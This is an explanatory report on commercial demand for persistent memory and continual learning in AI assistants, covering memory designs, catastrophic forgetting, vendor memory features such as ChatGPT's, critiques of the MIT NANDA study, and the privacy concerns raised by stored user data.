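# Commercial demand for persistent memory and continual learning in AI assistants

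## How an AI assistant can remember and learn after release

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. An assistant that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser, is usually called an agent. Persistent memory is information kept outside the model after a session ends and put back into its input later. Continual learning is broader and includes any lasting change in an assistant's behavior that comes from its use after release, whether the change is stored in persistent memory or in the model itself.

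Employers want an assistant that picks up a job roughly as a new employee does, and vendors gain customers who would lose something by switching to a rival. Such an assistant also poses safety risks, mostly because one that changes with use can behave differently from the version its developer tested. The size of the benefits and risks depends heavily on whether the assistant's experience is stored in text that a person can open and edit or in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

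### Fixed weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. During training, the model repeatedly predicts text, software measures the error, and an optimizer adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After release, the weights normally stay the same. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user who praises the model during a chat, which has no effect on the weights.

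Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, described the trust that static weights allow: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that updated on everyone's feedback would also be easy to sabotage, and Transformer notes that bad actors could push it into racism. Sharing one copy of a model also saves money, because a vendor can process many customers' requests in batches. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on an online forum, raises the question of what would happen to that saving if each customer had its own weights. Providers do update deployed models, but *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes them doing so every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

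Suppose an accounting firm uses an assistant with no memory features. On Monday, an employee tells it that "active customer" in the firm's reports excludes trial accounts, and it counts active customers correctly in that day's report. On Tuesday, a colleague opens a new session and asks for the same count. The assistant includes the trial accounts because the new session contains nothing from Monday's conversation.

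Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, have a compact way to write this down. Call the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$ by the name $z_{s,t}$. The response to an input $x$ is then a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ at every turn and in every session, so the input is the only thing that matters. Continual learning means that the state moves, and the paper (which mainly argues for testing how such systems change over time) names three levels according to what moves:

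- In-context: text accumulates within a session and disappears when the session ends.
- Storage-based: the system writes to an external store and can read from it in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed.
- Parameter-based: the weights, or other parameters of the system, change in response to experience.

One product can combine all of these. Memory stores and model weights can be specific to one user or shared by all users. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a customer orders) and new model versions, because neither is continuous adaptation to experience.

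Other writers define continual learning differently. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts only changes to a model's weights that result from deployment, which excludes the memory features in current chat products. The research group Epoch AI, in *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, defines it broadly, regardless of mechanism. This difference in definition probably explains some of the disagreement over whether assistants already learn on the job.

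### A longer context window

A model's context window is all the text it can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to working memory. Each message and reply adds to the text in the window, which is why the assistant could still apply the firm's definition an hour after receiving it. According to the same page, chat interfaces may drop the oldest text first when the window fills. In a very long session, the assistant can therefore lose the definition before the session ends.

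The simplest way to carry experience forward is to make the window so large that the session rarely has to end. Developers measure windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a million-token window holds about ten copies of the first Harry Potter book. Epoch AI estimates that an agent recording its screen at 250 tokens per image and two images per second would fill that window in 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. Text uses far fewer tokens. If a worker's reading, speech and thought come to about 100,000 tokens a day, they total roughly 35 million a year.

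Epoch AI also cites 30-fold annual growth in context lengths, which would close that gap in about a year. The largest advertised windows don't seem to have grown that fast. In January 2026, Transformer reported windows of 1 to 2 million tokens for several models, but Google's much older Gemini 1.5 Pro already held about 2 million. Google DeepMind had a 10-million-token version of that model but didn't release it because of the cost.

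Text in the model's window takes up a lot of memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid processing earlier text again. Patel gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. A million tokens would therefore take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the weights occupy. Training compresses text far more, with the weights taking up about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama's training data.

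Models can also lose coherence long before the context window is full. Epoch AI cites a test in which models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes begin to act erratically and lose large sums with room left in the window. Users see a milder version when a model keeps returning to an earlier mistake until the user gives up and opens a new chat.

The accounting firm's definition from Monday is stored in the text of one conversation. Anyone who has that conversation open can read it, and it doesn't affect anyone else's answers. To remove it, the firm has to start a new session, because typing "ignore what I said about trial accounts" adds a line but leaves the definition in the context window, where it can still influence the response.

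### Persistent memory

Persistent memory saves the definition from the conversation in storage that the next session can access. This changes the text in the model's context window but not the model itself. The three steps are writing, summarizing and retrieving.

At the writing step, the assistant or the software around it chooses what to keep. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a common arrangement in which the model, after finishing a task, writes a few short notes that should always be in the context window, such as "this company prefers German", and saves longer documentation in files for later reference. Choosing the notes is hard because the model has to work out what it knows from the current session that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will react to reading them. According to the essay, this difficulty is why ChatGPT saved many irrelevant memories when its memory feature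 was new.

Summarizing keeps the notes short enough to be usable. Models also do this within long sessions, replacing a long transcript with a summary and continuing from it, which developers call compaction. Anthropic recommends it as the main strategy for long-running conversations. But summaries lose information. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel complained that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. The firm's definition could lose its context in the same way. If "active customer excludes trial accounts" is shortened to "exclude trial accounts", the assistant may start leaving trials out of a sales forecast that should include them.

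Software retrieves stored notes at the start of a later session or partway through one. It may add short notes to the model's window every time. For a larger store, it searches for entries that look relevant to the new request and adds them next to it, a technique that Meta researchers introduced in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation. A stored fact has no effect until it is in the window, so if Tuesday's colleague asks about "current clients" and the search fails to connect that phrase with "active customer", the assistant answers without the note. The opposite error is bringing up a note where it is irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the model Kimi K2.5 still tended to do this with notes at the start of its window.

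The essay uses invented numbers to illustrate how long an assistant could rely on notes alone. If half of a 1-million-token window is reserved for the current task, and ten tasks a day each add 1,000 tokens of notes, the other half fills up in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, it would last 500 days. By then the vendor has probably released a better model, which can take over the notes and compress them further. This is an advantage over weights trained for one customer, which a new model can't use. The example assumes that a model can make good use of half a million tokens of notes at once, which the vending-machine results give some reason to doubt. Patel has a more basic objection, that notes pass on facts but not skills, just as a student can't learn the saxophone only by reading instructions.

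An assistant that keeps what it learns in notes can still get worse, even though its weights don't change. *DYNA* (2026), which describes a system that stores new information in an external database of linked facts, argues that this design is inherently safe from forgetting because the model never changes. That is true of the weights, but not necessarily of the assistant as a whole. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight learning methods on one open model, Qwen3-8B. One of them, GEPA, leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. Accuracy on finance questions rose by almost 40% while GEPA was learning to answer them, then fell nearly all the way back to where it started after GEPA moved on to biology. GEPA rewrites one shared set of instructions, so it risks more forgetting than a store of separate notes, but any memory that the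 model edits and condenses carries some of the same risk.

At the accounting firm, the definition is now a line of text in a database or file. The employee can read it, and perhaps the firm's administrator or the vendor can too, depending on permissions. If the assistant saved it to the employee's personal memory on Monday, it doesn't help the colleague on Tuesday. If the whole firm shares the memory, the definition fixes the colleague's report, but the assistant may also apply it to work for a client whose contracts count trial accounts as active. Deleting the definition is easy as long as the firm can find every copy, including the summaries and documentation that the assistant wrote from the original note.

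### Weight updates and catastrophic forgetting

A weight update puts the definition into the model. Someone first has to turn it into training data, such as a few hundred questions about customer counts with answers that leave out trial accounts. Further training then adjusts the weights until the model is likely to give those answers. Patel describes a more elegant method, on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model without a session in its context window to match the predictions it makes with the whole session there. The model would then retain the lessons of the session without needing the text. He worries that one user's sessions contain too little data for this training, and that the products that do learn this way therefore learn one thing from millions of users.

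Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In the most popular version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen and the model computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. A vendor can therefore cheaply store one adapter per customer and load it when that customer's requests come in. *Transformer* compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle manual.

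The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on something new degrades what it could do before. This happens because different skills share the same weights, and ordinary training adjusts those weights to reduce errors only on the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a tiny model of 2 million weights, trained on four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

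There are three standard kinds of remedy. Regularization penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known example, adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$, where $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of a weight and $F_i$ estimates its importance. The second kind adds capacity for new skills. The third, replay, mixes old data with new. *MSSR* (2026) explains that replay is usually the better choice for large models because reliable importance estimates are hard to get for billions of weights and extra architecture complicates deployment.

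Replay needs old data, which a firm that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't have. Marek and colleagues had the model generate the data instead. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, sampled text from it, and trained the model to minimize $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$, where the second term penalizes departures from its earlier outputs. This eliminated forgetting in the four-task experiment. When they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a hardware design language, a version of the same penalty almost eliminated the drop in performance on three general-knowledge tests.

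A model whose weights already hold nearly as much as they can must overwrite something to learn more, even with replay. In these experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones that started from the same level of performance, but Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. The experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so they don't settle whether larger models forget less.

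The evidence is mixed on whether adapters such as LoRA reduce forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less, with a clear advantage when the new material was programming and a much smaller one when it was mathematics. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, but the combined system can still lose old skills while the adapter is active.

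Newer methods try to change fewer weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) added a large table of memory slots to a model and updated only a few at a time, which taught it single facts with much less forgetting than LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the method on a small model, with more modest results. The model gained 2.5 percentage points on medical exam questions, and its general abilities stayed within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced larger gains on the exam questions but also more forgetting.

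As of October 2026, forgetting was still an open problem. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of it to the output weights for words that never occur in the new training data. Their one-line change to the optimizer removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights. Editing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%.

The accounting firm's definition is now spread over a great many weights and mixed with everything else the model knows, so nobody can open a file and read it. The only way to check it is to ask the model questions and see how it counts. An adapter for the firm alone applies the new rule only to the firm's own users, while an update to the vendor's general model applies it to every customer. Under pooled learning, where a vendor combines lessons from many customers into one model, another company's assistant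 may begin to leave out trial accounts even though nobody there asked for it.

Removing the rule later is the hard part. A developer can train the model on the opposite rule, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* shows how easily a correction can affect other knowledge. The experiment gave Qwen3-8B facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and tested it on both those facts and others that hadn't changed. Under one method, which trains the model while keeping it close to its own previous predictions, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reinforcement learning method did better and was the only weight-changing method without a tradeoff between scores on changed and unchanged facts, but it did badly in another test with noisy feedback. These results come from one fairly small model, and corrections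 may have fewer side effects in a larger one.

The firm can also unload its adapter, or the vendor can restore an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), but either step erases everything else the assistant has learned since then. If the rule went into the vendor's general model, the firm can't do either itself and has to ask the vendor.

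## What vendors have shipped and what buyers say they want

Most memory features in the big consumer assistants use persistent memory, not weight updates. OpenAI, Google, Apple, Anthropic and Microsoft have all built some version since 2024, so they presumably expect it to pay off. It is harder to tell whether customers want it as much, because vendors publish little about how people use memory and many surveys of buyers come from companies that sell to them.

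### Memory features since 2024

ChatGPT got memory first. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced on February 13 that a small share of users would test the feature. The stated reason was that users would no longer have to repeat themselves. A coffee shop owner, for example, could ask for a post about a new location without explaining the business again. By September 2024 the feature had reached free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a paying user's past chats as well as the list of saved memories, and free users got a lighter version that June.

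In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a new memory design for ChatGPT, and its *Dreaming* describes the old one's faults. The 2024 version wrote notes only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." The notes also went stale, so ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. The new design, "Dreaming," is a background process that reads many past chats and keeps rewriting a description of the user. Once the trip is over, it changes the note to say that the user went to Singapore. A first version of Dreaming had run alongside saved memories since April 2025, but OpenAI didn't consider it good enough to work alone.

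OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT remembers facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. According to AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new one. The score on questions whose answers depend on the date rose from 9.4% to 75.1%. These are big improvements, but OpenAI wrote the test prompts to require memory. By OpenAI's description, the recall test scores a model on whether it correctly uses the relevant stored fact. Such a test can't measure how often ChatGPT brings up a fact where it doesn't belong, or what fraction of ordinary requests need memory.

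OpenAI's efficiency work may be better evidence of what it expects. It cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which made it practical to offer them the feature. A company wouldn't normally do this unless it thought memory would keep free users around or move some of them to a paid plan. OpenAI's public explanation is only that memory makes ChatGPT more helpful. Its April 2025 update said, "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes," which would also make the product harder to leave.

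Google uses a wider range of data. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* distinguishes two features. Personal Intelligence, which Google launched on January 14, 2026, can draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and other Google services if users opt in to those connections. The other feature, which Google introduced about six months earlier, learns from past Gemini chats. It is on by default, even for users who tap "Not now" when Gemini offers Personal Intelligence. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that Google has since added a summary of what Gemini remembers, which paying users in the United States can edit line by line.

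Apple's version relies more on data that a person already has. At its 2026 developer conference, the company presented an assistant that searches messages, emails and photos for what it calls personal context. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude also have memory. Copilot lets users edit or delete individual entries, and Anthropic describes Claude's memory as a setting that users enable. In *AI memory explained*, Kumari describes memory as a way for these companies to stand out as they try to understand users better than their rivals do.

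Five large companies have added similar memory features to their assistants. These probably shouldn't count as five independent signs of demand, since a company may add memory mainly because its competitors have it.

### How people use memory

In its announcements, OpenAI doesn't report how many people turn memory off, or whether those who leave it on stay with ChatGPT longer. The closest substitute is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied ChatGPT histories shared by 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. Of these users, 65 had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in all. The researchers searched the message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found that only 84 entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request, and that ChatGPT created the rest without being asked.

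*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found nearly the same thing in a larger group of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of these, 766 (72%) had saved memories, and they had asked the assistant to save fewer than 5% of their 7,051 entries.

The other 28% may include people who turned memory off, as Zaman and Hoque suggest, but it may also include people who never wrote anything ChatGPT would save, so it isn't an opt-out rate. It also misses people who used memory and later turned it off, because they would still have entries in their chat history. Both studies used volunteers recruited online. Dash and colleagues also required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use, so their sample leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT a few times and gave up.

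About a third of these fairly heavy users (25 of 80) wanted control over memory enough to ask ChatGPT at least once to remember or forget something. This is probably the most informative number for demand, though the keyword search likely missed some requests, such as "from now on, answer in German." The rest may also value memory, since people have little reason to ask for a feature that works automatically. But they may equally not have noticed it, and the logs don't show which.

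The evidence that memory keeps users from switching assistants is weaker still. Between February and July 2026, the share of American AI users who named ChatGPT as their preferred tool fell by 5.9 percentage points to 33.7%, while Gemini's rose by 6.8 points to 18.2%, according to YouGov figures in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. ChatGPT's head start should have protected its position if memory tied people strongly to one assistant. But people who name a new favorite haven't necessarily stopped using the old one, and Gemini also had memory, along with access to years of Google data for those who allowed it. At most, the shift suggests that stored memories haven't stopped many people from changing favorites.

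### The MIT NANDA study

For employers, the best-known evidence is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025), a study from Project NANDA, an MIT group that works on infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They concluded that company AI projects stall mainly because most tools don't retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time, a problem they call the "learning gap".

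In one study, 66% of executives wanted systems that learn from feedback and 63% wanted systems that retain context. People were also asked whether they would give a task to an AI or to a junior colleague. For quick tasks such as emails and summaries, 70% preferred the AI, but 90% preferred the person for complex work, such as managing a client or a project lasting several weeks.

In the interviews, one corporate lawyer said she used ChatGPT for drafting because it gave better results than the $50,000 contract analysis tool her firm had bought. But she wouldn't use ChatGPT for high-stakes contracts, because it forgot clients' preferences and didn't learn from her edits. Another buyer complained that a tool was useful for a week and then kept repeating its mistakes. This is close to the new-employee comparison, since a firm would expect a junior lawyer to remember corrections.

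The study's interpretation of the 9-to-1 result is much less convincing. Challapally and colleagues write that memory and adaptability, not intelligence, separate the two kinds of task. But the executives were asked which worker they would choose, not why. An AI system in early 2025 was a poor choice for a multi-week project for several reasons, including unreliability, and most of these executives would presumably have picked the junior colleague even if the AI had remembered everything.

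The study's own ranking of barriers to wider use also fits badly with its conclusion. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about output quality second, ahead of poor user experience, weak executive sponsorship and the difficulty of managing change. Lack of memory isn't on that list, though it appears in a separate chart of obstacles to using AI in core work, where the complaints include "It doesn't learn from our feedback." But all four complaints in that chart concern learning, context, customization or adaptation, so it provides no comparison with price or accuracy.

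The samples were also small and not random. With 52 randomly chosen organizations, a result of 66% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and with 153 randomly chosen people it would be 7 or 8. The actual samples were people at industry conferences and organizations willing to discuss their AI projects, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that such organizations may differ from others. They don't give the wording of the question behind the 66% and 63% figures, or the number of people who answered it. They also put the share of AI budgets going to sales and marketing at about 70% on one page and about 50% on the next, which is a reason to be cautious about their other figures.

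Newspapers mostly repeated another number from the study, that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, checked the chart behind that figure. It shows that 60% of organizations had investigated custom or task-specific tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had implemented one successfully. So a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three companies.

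Challapally and colleagues also define success in two ways. In one place they count a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, but in their appendix success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), Futuriom objected that they never explain where the 95% comes from. Jitterbit, which sells automation software, later surveyed businesses already using AI, and only 2.5% reported a failed project or a negative return (Jitterbit, 2026). The groups behind both figures had an interest in the results they got. The gap between 95% and 2.5% is too large to come from sampling alone, and most of it probably comes from differences in what each group counted as failure.

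NANDA has a stake in the findings on memory in particular, because the study recommends agents with persistent memory and names NANDA's own framework as part of the solution. According to Wiblin, all four authors work on AI agents in some way, and the study has no conflict-of-interest disclosure. They may well believe in what they build, and could be right, but the study's figures on memory deserve strong skepticism.

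Even allowing for that, the study is decent evidence that many executives in early 2025 were annoyed by AI tools that didn't remember. It can't establish how many, or whether memory would have saved the projects that stalled. It's also old for this market. The interviews ended a year before OpenAI's new memory design, and the study describes ChatGPT's memory as a beta feature.

### Surveys of employers in 2026

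Newer surveys are larger but tend to cover slightly different questions. In spring 2026, the Harris Poll surveyed 1,640 IT decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. Campus Technology's *Content Infrastructure, Governance Lag Behind Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 96% of organizations said it was important or very important for agents to have access to internal content and knowledge.

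This is strong evidence that companies want assistants to know about the company, but not that they want continual learning. An agent can look up the definition of "active customer" in a document every time, without remembering anything from its previous task. If the knowledge is already written down, looking it up may be all a company needs. Memory adds more when the knowledge exists only in corrections, habits and conversations, which is also the kind that a new employee takes longest to pick up. The 96% figure doesn't measure how much of a typical job depends on that kind of knowledge.

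The other 2026 surveys put reliability and control first:

- ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) lists the top barriers to using agents as reliability and made-up answers (43%), security and privacy (42%), and accuracy (40%).
- In Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, 47% of businesses ranked security, traceability, guardrails and the ability to audit a tool as a top consideration when buying one. In software and technology companies it was 61%.
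- Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of security decision-makers named AI agents as a concern. The research firm adds that companies have to log every action an agent takes and be able to defend it to an auditor, and that this currently costs too much.

ChapsVision and Jitterbit both sell software to the companies they survey, and Jitterbit advertises its own accountability features right below the result on accountability. Still, the answers are plausible and agree with the NANDA ranking, where output quality came near the top. None of these figures directly measures demand for learning. A buyer worried about reliability might like an assistant that stops repeating mistakes but dislike one whose answers change from month to month. To satisfy both wishes, the assistant would have to change where someone has corrected it and nowhere else, which is hard to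 promise with present methods.

### What users ask for

Users rarely mention memory when asked open questions about AI. In December 2025, an AI system interviewed 80,508 Claude users for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* and asked, among other things, what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Anthropic sorted the answers into nine aims, none of which is about an assistant that remembers. The most common were doing better work (18.8%), personal change (13.7%) and managing daily life (13.5%).

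Interviewees named what they wanted to get done, and an assistant that handles someone's schedule or coaches them through a difficult year would have to remember a lot, so their answers are weak evidence against demand for memory. Some people who struggle with focus and organization described AI as an outside support for planning and memory. But nothing in the interviews suggests that users would choose memory over accuracy. Unreliability was the most common worry (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

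People who have used memory describe it as both helpful and tiresome. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study of disabled people who use AI, has some of the clearest examples of the benefit. One participant, who uses a wheelchair, mentioned it once and found it interesting that the assistant later offered accessible ideas without a reminder. Another said, "It feels like it knows me better." This helps a lot when someone would otherwise have to explain a disability in every new chat. The study also makes clear that a disclosure made once, for one purpose, becomes available in every later conversation.

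When Brian Del Rosario, a Utah software engineer, wanted his chatbot to leave his wife out of a trip, he told it that they had separated. It then began to connect his busy schedule and a bad day at work with the divorce. He objected, but it "wouldn't let go of it," he said in Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. The article describes other problems with chatbot memory. A parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms may later get productivity advice for an attention problem the parent doesn't have, and two people who share an account may see each other's plans. These individual stories can't show how common the problem is. But Del Rosario's chatbot remembered the fact correctly, so recall scores like OpenAI's could rise while some users become less happy.

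### Privacy and the wish for an assistant that learns

*REMORA* (2026), which presents a voice assistant that remembers conversations for its user, includes a survey of 50 people. Of these, 64% answered yes or maybe to an assistant that listens with consent, and 92% were at least slightly concerned about privacy, so many people gave both answers. They worried mostly about data security and unauthorized access, and less about whether the assistant would answer correctly. The sample is small, and combining "yes" with "maybe" counts many hesitant people as interested.

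A larger survey, by the market research firm Circana, found that 65% of consumers were interested in AI on at least one of their devices. PC Gamer's *One-third of consumers don't want AI on their devices* reports that 59% of the rest cited privacy, while nearly two thirds said their devices already did what they needed. So privacy may not be the main limit on demand for AI in general, but it probably matters more for memory, which depends on personal information.

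People also distinguish between an assistant that remembers them and a company that trains its models on their chats. In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, 58% were uncomfortable with such training. More than half didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots use chats for training by default, and only 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and chose the questions, so the percentages may overstate people's concern.

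Five of the disabled interviewees, however, found it more acceptable for a company to reuse their information for training if it wasn't tied to their identity and served a collective purpose. One hoped that training might correct the models' stereotypes about disabled people. Vendors can try to meet those conditions by training a shared model on anonymous data, but personal memory can't meet them because it has to be tied to a particular person to be useful.

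Companies tend to draw the line at mixing their data with other companies' data. Buyers in the NANDA interviews wanted clear data boundaries from a vendor, among other things, and one explained, "I can't risk client data mixing with someone else's model." That concern rules out pooled learning, at least for client data, but still allows an assistant that learns within one company. Most of the teams interviewed were willing to train an AI system if the benefits were clear and guardrails were in place. OpenAI's terms make the same distinction. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on content from business accounts, although those accounts can have memory.

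A company that accepts learning only from its own data gets an assistant that can't learn from the mistakes it made at other companies. The assistant also has less data to learn from, and Patel's worry that one user's sessions contain too little for training the weights would apply to many small firms too. Persistent memory is the obvious choice under these conditions, since a single note can correct a mistake.

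The same problem then arises inside the company. An accounting firm has to keep its clients' information apart, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a setting for this called project-only memory. Chats in a project can draw on each other but not on anything outside it, and chats elsewhere can't draw on the project. If the firm sets up a project for each client, a rule about trial accounts can't spread to a client whose contracts define "active customer" differently. But if an employee working for one client teaches the assistant that the partners want every table to show last year's figures, that lesson stays in the project too, and someone has to repeat it for each of the other clients. A human accountant would carry over the formatting rule and keep the client's figures confidential, but the setting separates information only by project, so it confines both.

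The conflict is clearest in regulated work. OpenAI turns off its improved memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace. Administrators can make it available, but OpenAI's contract for handling protected health information doesn't cover the feature, and the company tells customers not to enter such information when using it. A hospital that wants an assistant to learn how its wards handle patients can therefore use the improved memory only for work that doesn't involve protected health information.

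Company information can end up in an AI assistant's memory even if the employer refuses to use the feature. In the NANDA study, workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. The caveats about that study apply here too. But if an employee does company work in a personal ChatGPT account with memory on, the account may accumulate useful information about the job, which the employer can't inspect or delete and the employee keeps after leaving. OpenAI may also use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned that setting off.

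Workers have the opposite problem with an account that their employer controls, because the employer can access it. This was one of six facts about chat privacy in DuckDuckGo's survey, and 43% of respondents knew none of them. In the same survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. DuckDuckGo asked the general public, not employees about their work accounts, so the survey doesn't measure how often people hold back at work. But an employee who understood the risk would have good reason to hold back, and the assistant would then learn less from them about the job.

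OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user asked. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants, and they classed 7% of all entries as especially sensitive under European data protection law. These figures are rough because a language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human reviewers only about three quarters of the time. Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of entries, but that figure mostly reflects a broad definition that includes age, gender and occupation. They found 135 entries, or about 2%, about stigmatized conditions such as mental illness or drug use. Even 2% matters because the entries can include details such as a person's treatment for opioid addiction, and ChatGPT saved nearly all of them without a request.

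Users can delete such notes, but it takes some work. A saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact completely to check the memory summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option leaves the original source in place. A temporary chat creates no memories, but the user has to know at the start that the conversation will turn sensitive.

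In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 users who had wanted an AI to forget something. They sorted the information into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, go beyond the usual legal lists. They recruited only people who had already wanted an AI to forget something, so the incidents can't show how common that wish is.

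The proposed remedy is a filter called FENCE. A user chooses categories once, and the filter keeps any conversation that touches them out of memory, while the assistant can still use the information in the current chat. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary after-the-fact deletion, and described FENCE as easier to use and more trustworthy. These participants evidently wanted an assistant with memory and control over what it remembered. But FENCE excludes whole conversations by default, so if someone mentions a panic attack while planning a project, the assistant won't remember the project details either unless the user makes an exception.

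## Whether a learning assistant is worth more to employers and vendors

Surveys suggest that tools that forget annoy many buyers, but they don't measure how much more those buyers would pay for an assistant that learns. Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known argument that such an assistant would be worth a lot more, in several essays since June 2025. He thinks employers would get a worker that improves with experience, and vendors would get customers who can't easily leave. His argument about employers is fairly convincing for jobs that depend on taste or unwritten habits. His argument about vendors is weaker, because if customers stay with an assistant for what it has learned about them, the same ability to learn would help a rival's assistant catch up.

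### What workers learn on the job

Patel (2025) starts from his own podcast, for which he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to do jobs such as tidying up transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models' work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. The models couldn't improve this way because they lost whatever they had picked up from his corrections by the end of the session. By early 2026, when he interviewed Anthropic's chief executive for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he thought a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of finding clips, but he still hired people to do it.

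Patel concludes that people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. An assistant that can't do this may handle many of a job's tasks but can't take over the job. He guesses that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train for it. Patel thinks this answer overlooks that each lab prepares its slides in its own way, so the model would need one training pipeline for this lab's macrophages and another for the lab's next small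 task. A new employee can learn both tasks from a colleague's explanation and some practice.

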